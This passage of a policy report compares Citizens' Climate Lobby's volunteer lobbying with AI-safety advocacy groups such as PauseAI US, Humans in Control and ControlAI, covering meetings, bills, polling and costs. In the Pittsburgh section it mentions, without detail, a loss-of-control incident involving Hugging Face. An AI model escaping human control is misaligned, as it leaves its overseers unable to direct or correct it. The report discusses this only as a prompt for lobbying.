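Volunteers thank the office immediately after a meeting, write again after two weeks and seek another meeting after four weeks or more. De Simone ranks any meeting with the Washington office, even by video, above a district meeting because the policy staff work in Washington. A Washington meeting suits a first conversation about policy, but congressional staff in a Congressional Management Foundation survey thought district meetings were better for building relationships. The guide does not cover dividing jobs among a team or sending minutes back to PauseAI.

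### PauseCon, April 2026

PauseCon took place in Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026. PauseAI US advertised it as its "first-ever nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying". Volunteers had to apply by 20 February, whereas anyone may register for CCL's summer lobby day. The agenda in PauseAI US's *PauseCon US* lists training first, then congressional meetings and a protest on the Monday, and the remaining meetings on the Tuesday.

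The fullest account is *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, by an attendee from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The attendee knew the subject much better than most first-time lobbyists and was enthusiastic about the event.

Volunteers all began by asking offices to support a treaty halting the development of the most advanced AI and to say publicly that AI poses a risk of extinction. As a compromise, they asked offices to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. They also asked members of the foreign affairs committees to hold a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty. The bill had been stuck in the Senate Commerce Committee, so they asked that committee's members to push for a floor vote.

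PauseAI US's main ask and compromise work like CCL's main and supporting asks, but with one advantage. CCL's supporting ask can be for a bill unrelated to its main ask, while an office that accepted PauseAI US's compromise still moved a step towards regulating advanced AI.

But PauseAI US starts with a much larger request, a treaty to halt AI. CCL and RESULTS tell volunteers to ask members of Congress for slightly more than they already support, and very few members are close to supporting such a treaty. PauseAI US asks for it deliberately, to shift the "Overton window", the range of policies that politicians treat as respectable. It expects most of its impact to come from making more moderate safety measures easier to pass. If that is right, a refused request can still do some good, but nobody could tell from the refusal whether the window had moved.

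The workshop also covered awkward questions. Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who campaigns against superintelligence, said a notoriously rude staffer had asked him whether his side were the idiots who wanted China to win. Leahy agreed that it would be foolish for the United States to pause alone, and said this was why the two countries had to negotiate, as rivals did in the Cold War. The staffer seemed interested. CCL's trainers would probably approve of Leahy's answer, since he began with the part of the objection he could accept.

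De Simone booked meetings for at least 60 people. CCL brought more than twelve times as many volunteers to its July lobby day, and its liaisons usually do the booking. Central booking made sense for a first conference, but the attendee regretted getting so little practice at what seemed one of the hardest steps. The volunteers will have to book their own meetings to keep up the relationships from home.

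When volunteers couldn't get an appointment, they dropped in, left material and asked whom to contact. The attendee went to five offices in two days. Staff for Representatives Robert Menendez and Donald Norcross and Senator Andy Kim, all New Jersey Democrats, held meetings, but nobody was free at Senator Cory Booker's office. Representative Veronica Escobar, a Texas Democrat, had planned to attend the meeting at her office but could only say hello because of a vote.

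The staffers asked good questions, including one about how soon the danger might arrive. The attendee thought the meetings made progress but conceded that it is a staffer's job to be friendly. Some of the New Jersey volunteers left with a possible lead to at least two more offices. The attendee does not report that any office cosponsored a bill or made a public statement afterwards.

PauseAI DC held a protest on the Capitol's west lawn, with a police permit, from 4 to 6 p.m. on a Monday. On the event page, *PauseAI Capitol Day of Action*, 53 people had signed up. Few passers-by paid attention, and one attendee thought the protest was mainly valuable for making participants feel part of a movement. CCL's lobby days don't include a comparable protest.

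The day before PauseCon opened, someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server, so Elmore faced questions about the attack on arriving in Washington. Goldman reports that both PauseAI and PauseAI US have rejected violence, and that Elmore had earlier expelled two activists who wanted to break the law in protests.

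PauseAI US asks for the same courtesy as CCL inside congressional offices, but not outside them. In a talk at PauseCon, Elmore called for "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", which CCL's rules on respect would exclude. The international PauseAI has withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US over such tactics, and the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quotes its rule against attacking people's character. Some commenters there defended Elmore, arguing that campaigners have to be able to judge the people building a dangerous technology.

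### What PauseAI US can count

PauseAI US reports that it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted over 5,000 calls and emails. The figures are undated. In April 2026 it had about 30 local groups and hoped to have about 75 within the year, so either the number has risen since then or some of the 50 no longer meet.

CCL held more than twice as many meetings as these 194 on one Tuesday in July 2026. The 194 meetings may include many that De Simone attended without volunteers. He had spoken to 16 offices by late 2024 and planned to reach more than 50 others in the following six months.

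PauseAI US says that 500 calls from its supporters helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. That is less than one call per member of Congress. The calls may have mattered in a few offices, but as with many of CCL's claims, the only evidence is that supporters called and the outcome was the one they wanted.

More promisingly, one local organiser at PauseCon said he had followed up with his representative's office for weeks until he persuaded them, although the published account doesn't say what the office then did. Other organisers described how they find people. One talks to people queuing at a music festival. Another runs a petition table where strangers ask whether the petition is for or against AI, and many sign as soon as they hear that it is against. This collects names quickly, but people who sign because they dislike AI may not want to spend an afternoon lobbying for a treaty.

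### Humans in Control

Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, describes itself as "cross-partisan" and wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people can't control. To reach people who don't start from that worry, it also talks about jobs, data centres, child safety and scams. It says its language of common-sense rules, accountability and protecting families has been well received across party lines, but admits it still has work to do to build a politically diverse team.

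It calls its structure a "snowflake". Paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams. If one paid organiser trains ten leaders and each leads ten people, that organiser can support 110 volunteers while keeping in touch with only ten. CCL has even more volunteers per staff member, with 24 staff and more than 20,000 active volunteers by its own figures, but it took many years to build the chapters that make this possible.

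The main weakness is the reliance on volunteer leaders, since members of a ten-person team may leave if their leader quits. Humans in Control says the important test is whether volunteers stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that keep going without close staff direction. It says it is too early to tell. CCL's experience suggests caution about doing without close staff direction, since losing its regional directors may have reduced its summer turnout.

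Jon Warnow took over as executive director on 10 August 2026. He co-founded the climate group 350.org, helped organise the People's Climate March and has worked on congressional and presidential campaigns. His background is a direct link to the climate movement's marches and mass campaigns rather than to CCL's quiet meetings.

CCL lobbies whoever is in office, while Humans in Control is organising first in states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where volunteers can ask candidates at their events what they would do about AI. It hopes the winner will take executive action in early 2029. Like CCL, it has a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4) arm, and the 501(c)(4) can pay for work with candidates that the 501(c)(3), a charity, can't.

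The group has published no count of volunteers, chapters or meetings with congressional offices. In the second half of 2026 it was forming teams, giving talks in several states and planning a national day of local presentations for 14 November. Most of this is recruitment, and no congressional office appears to have acted because of the group's work yet.

Humans in Control's leaders acknowledge that the group might grow too slowly to matter in 2028. They also recognize that people might join because of present-day harms and have no interest in loss of control, or might push for policies that don't reduce the largest risks. CCL guards against that last problem by having its national staff choose the lobbying requests and requiring training before anyone lobbies. Humans in Control plans to use training, community agreements and a clear set of messages.

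### The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition

One volunteer started the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition in February 2026 and spends two to six hours a week on it. Its members are local organisations. The League of Women Voters of Greater Pittsburgh and the city's musicians' union joined early, and then recruitment slowed. The founder had expected to need at least 15 organisations before a congressional office would take the coalition seriously, but found at the first meeting that a handful was enough.

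CCL's chapters usually begin with individuals and seek endorsements later, as the Asheville chapter did with the breweries. The Pittsburgh founder began with endorsements, which is quicker, and a member of Congress may already know the organisations. But a union can give its endorsement without committing to send anyone to a meeting.

The founder recommends phoning the district office and asking to meet in person, often within a week. Senators' AI staff are in Washington, so for senators the district meeting is a way to get an introduction to them for a later video call. The founder leaves a one-page summary and has asked members to work towards an international treaty and to introduce a non-binding resolution in favour of one. The resolution is a first step that commits members to little, as Chris Gibson's 2015 climate resolution was for Republicans.

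The staffer at the first meeting was already worried about extinction risk and had been urging the congressman he worked for to take it more seriously. Each time, the congressman answered that he needed to see that his constituents considered it a top priority.

After a later loss-of-control incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the founder sent good coverage of it to an existing contact in the office. This led to a longer meeting with the legislative assistant who handles AI, who has welcomed regular updates since. Aides have dozens of subjects to follow, so a reliable volunteer who reads about one of them every day is useful to them.

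So far the founder has an ongoing relationship with one House office and is approaching others, at least one of which has been slow to reply. The founder reports no laws, public statements or other legislative results, and calls the approach promising based on a single case.

The congressman's answer is evidence that constituents could make a difference. da Rui and Fournes report a similar answer from Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. However, asking for more support can also be a polite way to say no. None of these groups has yet reported testing this by bringing a legislator more voters and seeing whether the legislator then acts.

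### Between the meetings

CCL differs most from the AI groups in what it does between visits. Alison Holtzschue has been its liaison to one Florida Senate office since November 2019, first under Marco Rubio and now under his successor, Ashley Moody, according to CCL's *Tech company founder Alison Holtzschue joins CCL governing board* (2026). None of the three AI groups is old enough to have had a volunteer liaison for that long, and none has published a system for appointing liaisons.

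AI safety groups understand why lasting relationships with congressional offices matter. PauseAI US told the volunteers at PauseCon to treat their meetings as a beginning. *Cheat sheet*, a card that one volunteer prepared for congressional meetings about AI, includes the line "You're building a relationship, not delivering a pitch and running." It also recommends ControlAI's lessons from briefing lawmakers, so at least some AI volunteers are learning to lobby from other AI groups. But this advice doesn't establish who will write to the office months later, or who will take over when that person moves away.

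Record-keeping is also limited. PauseAI US has tried to raise $10,000 for two years' use of a database that would log supporters' calls automatically, and its fundraising page showed $6,375 raised. At the time, it was asking callers to report their calls on a Google form and admitted that many could go uncounted. It has not described keeping anything like CCL's meeting minutes. If the people at PauseCon did not share their notes, PauseAI US has lost much of what the offices told them.

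De Simone deliberately met both Republicans and Democrats in his first months in Washington, and learned to present a pause as a way to make innovation safe. PauseCon drew people from Idaho and Alaska as well as New York and California, which should help with Republican offices. CCL goes further by recruiting conservative volunteers and giving them their own lobby day. The attendee from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute met only Democratic offices, which had little influence over Republican-controlled committees.

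In the table, "partial" means a weaker or informal version of the practice. "Not found" means there is no public evidence of it, though the group may do it privately.

| Practice | CCL | PauseAI US | Humans in Control | Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass lobby day | Documented | Documented, with at least 60 people | Not found | Not found |
| Standing liaison | Documented | Partial: volunteers follow up, but no roster | Not found | Partial: the founder, with one office |
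| Meeting script | Documented | Documented | Not found | Partial: set requests and a one-page summary |
| Two-party recruitment | Documented | Partial: staff have met both parties | Partial: a stated aim, not yet achieved | Not found |
| Local chapters | Documented | Documented | Partial: forming, with no count | Partial: one city, made up of organisations |
| Single shared ask | Documented until 2022, several since | Documented: a treaty, with a fallback | Partial: a shared goal, but no request to offices | Partial: two requests, both about a treaty |
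| Record-keeping | Documented | Partial: calls, but no shared minutes | Not found | Not found |

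## What carries over to AI and what does not

CCL built its method for a problem that unfolds over decades, and for most of its history it asked for one policy. AI moves much faster, and AI campaigners disagree about what Congress should do. They also have advantages that CCL lacked, including worried voters in both parties and Republican senators who put their names on AI bills.

### Time

CCL's results took years. Its volunteers asked for a carbon fee for almost ten years before anyone introduced a matching bill, and they lobbied on permitting for about four years before a law passed.

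AI models change much faster. METR, which tests them, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. If that pace held, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold during a single two-year Congress.

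ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the trend's doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the benchmarks are a good guide to ordinary work. Naam calculates that extrapolating METR's chart gives task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's models handle inside the company, and 41 times longer than Google's models handle inside Google.

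If Naam is right, campaigners have more time than the benchmarks imply. But AI is also starting to speed up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises another METR study, which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Teresa Welch's chapter took 12 years to win a congressman's public support for a carbon dividend, and an AI group can't plan on having that long.

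Relationships that AI advocates build for one campaign may shorten the next. CCL recruited its liaisons to ask for a carbon fee, then had the same network ask for permitting reform. Within six weeks of the permitting bill's introduction, CCL had volunteers on Capitol Hill pressing for it, while a group unknown to congressional offices would have spent those weeks introducing itself.

Old relationships help a group get a new request in front of Congress quickly, but there is much less evidence that they help it change minds quickly. CCL had been lobbying for a carbon fee for twelve years by 2021, when it needed Joe Manchin's vote and didn't get it.

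AI groups have few long-standing relationships with congressional offices, but even a recent one can help when events move fast. The founder of the Pittsburgh coalition had known one congressional office for less than a year when the Hugging Face incident led to a longer meeting there. Groups could also recruit people who already know an office through another cause. An aide might already trust a former CCL liaison or a union officer, and a training course can't give a new volunteer that trust.

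Congress's slowness also weakens the case against patient lobbying. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any that don't pass by January 2027 will have to start again in the new Congress. AI groups could copy CCL's practice of making friendly visits first, so that they know the new aides before the bills come back.

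### One bill or several

From late 2018, CCL's volunteers could name their bill by number. An aide who deals with AI hears a much wider range of requests. PauseAI US wants a treaty to halt development, while others want tests, audits or liability rules. Senators disagree too. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three competing proposals in September: Kennedy's kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, and Josh Hawley's safety bill. None had a date for a vote.

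AI companies also draft their own bills. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that a leaked bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. An office could truthfully tell a volunteer that it supports an AI safety bill and mean this one, so a vague request for support achieves very little.

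However, the campaigners agree on more than this suggests. In September, a broad coalition that included Consumer Reports and Humans in Control asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced models, and urged them not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

By December, three bills offered much of this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

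| Bill | Backers | Main difference | What a volunteer could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (House, discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | A promise to cosponsor it on introduction |
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Adam Schiff, Democrat | A licence before any advanced model's release, with testing by independent bodies | Cosponsorship |
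| FRONTIER Act, revised (House) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Testing by independent bodies, but no binding federal safety standards | Cosponsorship |

SAFE looks like the best main request for House offices. It already has a Republican backer, and a volunteer can explain it in a sentence: government inspectors should test the most powerful AI systems and be able to stop the dangerous ones. It could also satisfy some people who would prefer a treaty, because it would let the regulator require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues point out that this could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

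Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months, though, which is five doublings at METR's rate. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Volunteers could make a shorter delay their supporting ask.

The Senate is harder because MONITOR has no Republican backer. Volunteers meeting a Republican senator might do better to ask for a Senate version of SAFE, or for a vote on the bill from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that both senators were pressing congressional leaders for that vote in September.

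Some people doubt that a large movement could stick to any sensible request. Transformer reports that the researcher Anton Leicht has argued that simplistic slogans would take over such a movement and lead it to promote unworkable policies. Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety, fears that an alliance with general opponents of AI would bring in passionate people who misunderstand the problem. His example is the argument over data centres' water use.

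CCL chooses its volunteers' requests centrally and requires training. This partly addresses the worry, because a volunteer who joined for another reason still asks for the same thing as everyone else. AI groups could copy this discipline without CCL's thirteen-year commitment to one policy. They could agree on a bill for one Congress and review the choice when that Congress ends.

### Voters and sponsors in both parties

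Most Americans in both parties think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults that the research centre AP-NORC conducted in late September 2026. In the poll, 64% of adults held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% of all adults thought AI was moving too slowly. Similar shares of each party wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

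Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet, as 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Although the Republicans were nearly level with the Democrats, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67% disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI.

A poll like this shows that people are worried, but not that the worry would affect their vote. Limits on carbon dioxide had more public support than congressional staff realised, and the carbon fee still failed. That is a reason to bring constituents to the office, since an aide will find it harder to ignore a person from the district than a percentage.

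In Congress, the party split is harder to interpret. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three main bills. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, co-led the original FRONTIER Act but has not signed on to the revised one, though Trahan says they are still talking. CCL's carbon bill had four Republican backers in 2018 and had lost them all by 2021.

Republicans are writing AI bills themselves, whereas in 2014 Jay Butera struggled to find a Republican willing to be the first to join a group with "climate" in its name. Kennedy and Hawley each had an AI bill in September, when *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce another within days. Trump has resisted slowing AI down because of competition with China, but his administration has an approval process for new models. A volunteer could tell a Republican office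 that the MONITOR bill would in effect write that process into law.

AI therefore still looks less partisan than climate was when CCL's bill came before Congress. But climate was also less partisan in CCL's early years. In 2008, a year after the group began, the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, was promising a cap-and-trade scheme. AI could become more partisan too, as climate did. No floor vote has yet shown how many Republicans would support a strong AI bill, and the Climate Solutions Caucus looked impressive until its members had to vote on a carbon tax.

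Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Republicans may come to see regulation as a Democratic cause if Democrats alone promote AI bills. The bills will still need Trump's signature and enough Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become polarised and that AI campaigners had to avoid this "at all costs". The lesson from CCL is to recruit conservatives early and give them their own meetings with Republican offices. Volunteers could also leave the environmental harm from data centres out of those meetings, because the AP-NORC poll found that the parties disagree much more about this harm than about human control.

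### Lobbying and protesting in the same week

CCL avoids confrontation, so congressional offices that meet with its volunteers know what to expect. PauseAI US held congressional meetings and a protest on the same day in April 2026, so an aide could have met with a polite constituent and then seen the same organisation demonstrating on the lawn outside.

Protest can help people who lobby quietly. Cathy Rogers, a research consultant at Social Change Lab, told Transformer that a confrontational group can raise an issue's profile, which helps everyone working on it. She cited Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group said it had not achieved its goals, but more moderate groups then made progress on the issue. Rogers also warned that violence can discredit a whole movement. In late 2025 OpenAI locked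 down its San Francisco offices over a purported threat by an activist, and PauseAI had to issue a statement condemning violence.

In Rogers's example, one set of groups blocked the roads and another made the progress on policy. That supports having both kinds of group, but not having one organisation do both jobs. An AI group that wants to use CCL's method could leave protests to others, or at least hold them in a different week and aim them at companies, as Michael Trazzi did when he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025.

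PauseAI US's volunteers got their meetings in April even though the group also protests. But the one detailed account of those meetings describes only Democratic offices, and nobody has compared how offices treat groups that protest with how they treat groups that don't. Protesting is most likely to hurt lobbying among Republicans, whom the AI groups need most.

Quiet lobbying may also suit more of the available volunteers. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that its protests are often small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". They might prefer a half-hour meeting with an aide.

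### Paid advocates

AI groups could also pay staff to brief lawmakers instead of relying on volunteers, as ControlAI does in Britain. Between December 2024 and 5 May 2026, about three of its staff persuaded 125 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies to sign a statement that calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and warns that superintelligent AI would endanger national security. The staff started with no contacts in Parliament, held more than 160 meetings, and won over about half of the politicians they met who hadn't already supported the campaign.

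That comes to about 94 recruits a year, or 31 for each employee working on Parliament. The table compares this with some of the British campaigns that lgonza and a co-author studied. The last column divides each campaign's yearly figure by their estimate of its parliamentary staff.

| Campaign | Main method | Recruits per year | Per parliamentary employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Staff briefings | 94 | 31 |
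| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | Pressure from constituents | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | Public pressure and local referendums | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | Mass letter-writing | 118 | 6–12 |
| Results UK (global poverty) | Running parliamentary groups and events | 9 | 1–2 |

lgonza and the co-author conclude that briefings by paid staff recruited more politicians per employee than campaigns by constituents did. Their own figures don't clearly support this. Zero Hour relied on constituents, and depending on whether it had one or two people working on Parliament, it did either somewhat worse than ControlAI or somewhat better. Volunteers did much of its work, of course, and the comparison doesn't count their hours. It doesn't count the rest of ControlAI's staff either. Divided among all 9 to 15 employees, its 94 recruits a year come to between 6 and 10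 each.

The figure for Results UK is hardly a fair measure of the organization. It is the number of politicians in the parliamentary groups that Results UK supports, about 375, divided by the 40 years since its founding, as if its purpose throughout had been to recruit new names. Joining one of these parliamentary groups also commits a politician to less than signing ControlAI's statement does.

The comparison has an obvious conflict of interest, which both writers disclose. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a network that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The writers also chose the eight other campaigns themselves. They concede that gathering signatures is not the same as changing policy. ControlAI's supporters have secured two debates in the House of Lords and proposed an amendment on emergency shutdown powers,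 while the Big Ask, which scored poorly per employee, led to Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008.

ControlAI also asked its British subscribers to write to politicians. They sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. Meetings seem to work far better than form emails, whoever holds them.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) shows how fragile a paid group can be. Its staff lobbied in Washington for strong federal AI law and held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years. In three cases, offices accepted CAIP's proposed changes to their draft bills. Volunteers seldom have the expertise to do that. CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. A former employee blames both CAIP's mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, and funders who prefer research to advocacy. The same employee admits that nobody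 knows how much the work achieved.

CCL also depends on donations, but its volunteers make it more likely to survive setbacks. It lost all its regional directors in January 2025 and still held 402 meetings that July. Both paid and volunteer groups will face an AI industry that can outspend them. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer.

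Volunteers also have a vote in the member's district, which paid advocates can't offer. The Pittsburgh congressman wanted evidence that his constituents cared, and a professional from Washington couldn't have given him that.

### What it would take to cover Congress

CCL's July 2026 lobby day gives a rough idea of the numbers. 400 meetings with five people in each fill 2,000 places, so 750 volunteers attend about 2.7 meetings apiece. Covering all 535 voting members takes 2,675 places. At the same rate per person, that requires

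535 × 5 ÷ 2.67 ≈ 1,000 volunteers.

The 60 people at PauseCon could have staffed 32 offices on this basis. With smaller teams of two per meeting, about 400 volunteers could cover all of Congress.

Recruiting a thousand volunteers who cover every House district is harder than recruiting any thousand. If each volunteer were equally likely to live in any of the 435 districts, the chance that a particular district had none would be (434/435)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, so about 44 representatives would meet only volunteers from other districts. Real volunteers cluster in certain cities and university towns, which would leave even more districts without one.

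For the rest of the year, each office needs a liaison and a backup, which comes to 1,070 people in all. CCL reports having just over 700. If liaisons stay for three years on average, the group must find and train about 360 new ones every year to keep all 1,070 roles filled.

The cost estimate in the table assumes a lobby day in Washington and six employees to handle scheduling, training and policy. The travel figure is the $727 for a ticket and two hotel nights at CCL's 2022 conference, plus about $470 for transport and food.

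| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 people at $120,000 each, including overheads | $720,000 |
| Database and training materials | A round guess | $50,000 |
| Conference, rooms and travel | 1,000 volunteers at $1,200 each | $1,200,000 |
| Total | | $1,970,000 |

That is about $3,700 per office. Volunteers would pay most of it themselves, as CCL's do, leaving the organisation to pay $770,000. That estimate is probably too low, because CCL's two bodies spend more than five times as much, though they also support several hundred chapters. By one rough estimate from 2025, all direct advocacy on AI safety received about $20 million a year, so even CCL's full budget of $4.2 million would be affordable.

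If the goal is only for an aide to hear the argument, paid staff could do that for less than it costs to fly a thousand volunteers to Washington. In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time ControlAI employees briefed staff at more than 90 congressional offices, or roughly 100 offices per person per year. At that rate, five or six people could visit every office once a year for about $640,000.

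Volunteers make more sense for the work between visits. Suppose each liaison gives two hours a week and each backup gives one, for 50 weeks a year. Across 535 congressional offices, that comes to about 80,000 hours a year, or 40 full-time jobs. At $120,000 each, paid staff would cost $4.8 million a year and still wouldn't live in the districts where they're needed. An AI group with little money might therefore pay a few experts to give first briefings and help with bill text, and rely on volunteers for everything that depends on being local or staying in touch.

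### What to copy first

These practices run from cheapest to most expensive. Where costs are similar, the one with better evidence comes first.

1. **Calls and personal emails before a vote.** They cost almost nothing, and they have the best evidence, from randomised experiments in two state legislatures. The effect on Congress may be smaller, and ControlAI's results suggest that form emails do little.
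2. **Shared notes.** A standard form and a 48-hour deadline would keep what an office said from disappearing when a volunteer leaves. The evidence is anecdotal, but the cost is so low that it hardly matters.
3. **One bill with a smaller request ready.** This costs no money, but groups with different goals would have to agree. The 14 cosponsors of CCL's two small bills in 2024 are modest evidence that specific requests work.
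4. **District meetings with local endorsers.** These take an afternoon and a short drive. The evidence is a survey of congressional staff and the Pittsburgh coalition's single case.
5. **Liaisons for about 100 offices.** A group could begin with party leaders and the committees that handle AI bills. With backups, that takes 200 people and about 15,000 hours a year. The evidence consists mostly of success stories that CCL chose to publish.
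6. **Separate meetings for conservative volunteers.** Holding them online would keep the cost down. Nobody has shown that CCL's own conservative lobby days changed a vote.
7. **A national lobby day.** Covering 100 offices at CCL's ratio would take about 190 people and, at $1,200 each, nearly $230,000. After CCL's lobby day in November 2018, most of the volunteers who rated their meeting thought the office's support hadn't moved, so a new group should have its liaisons in place before paying for one.
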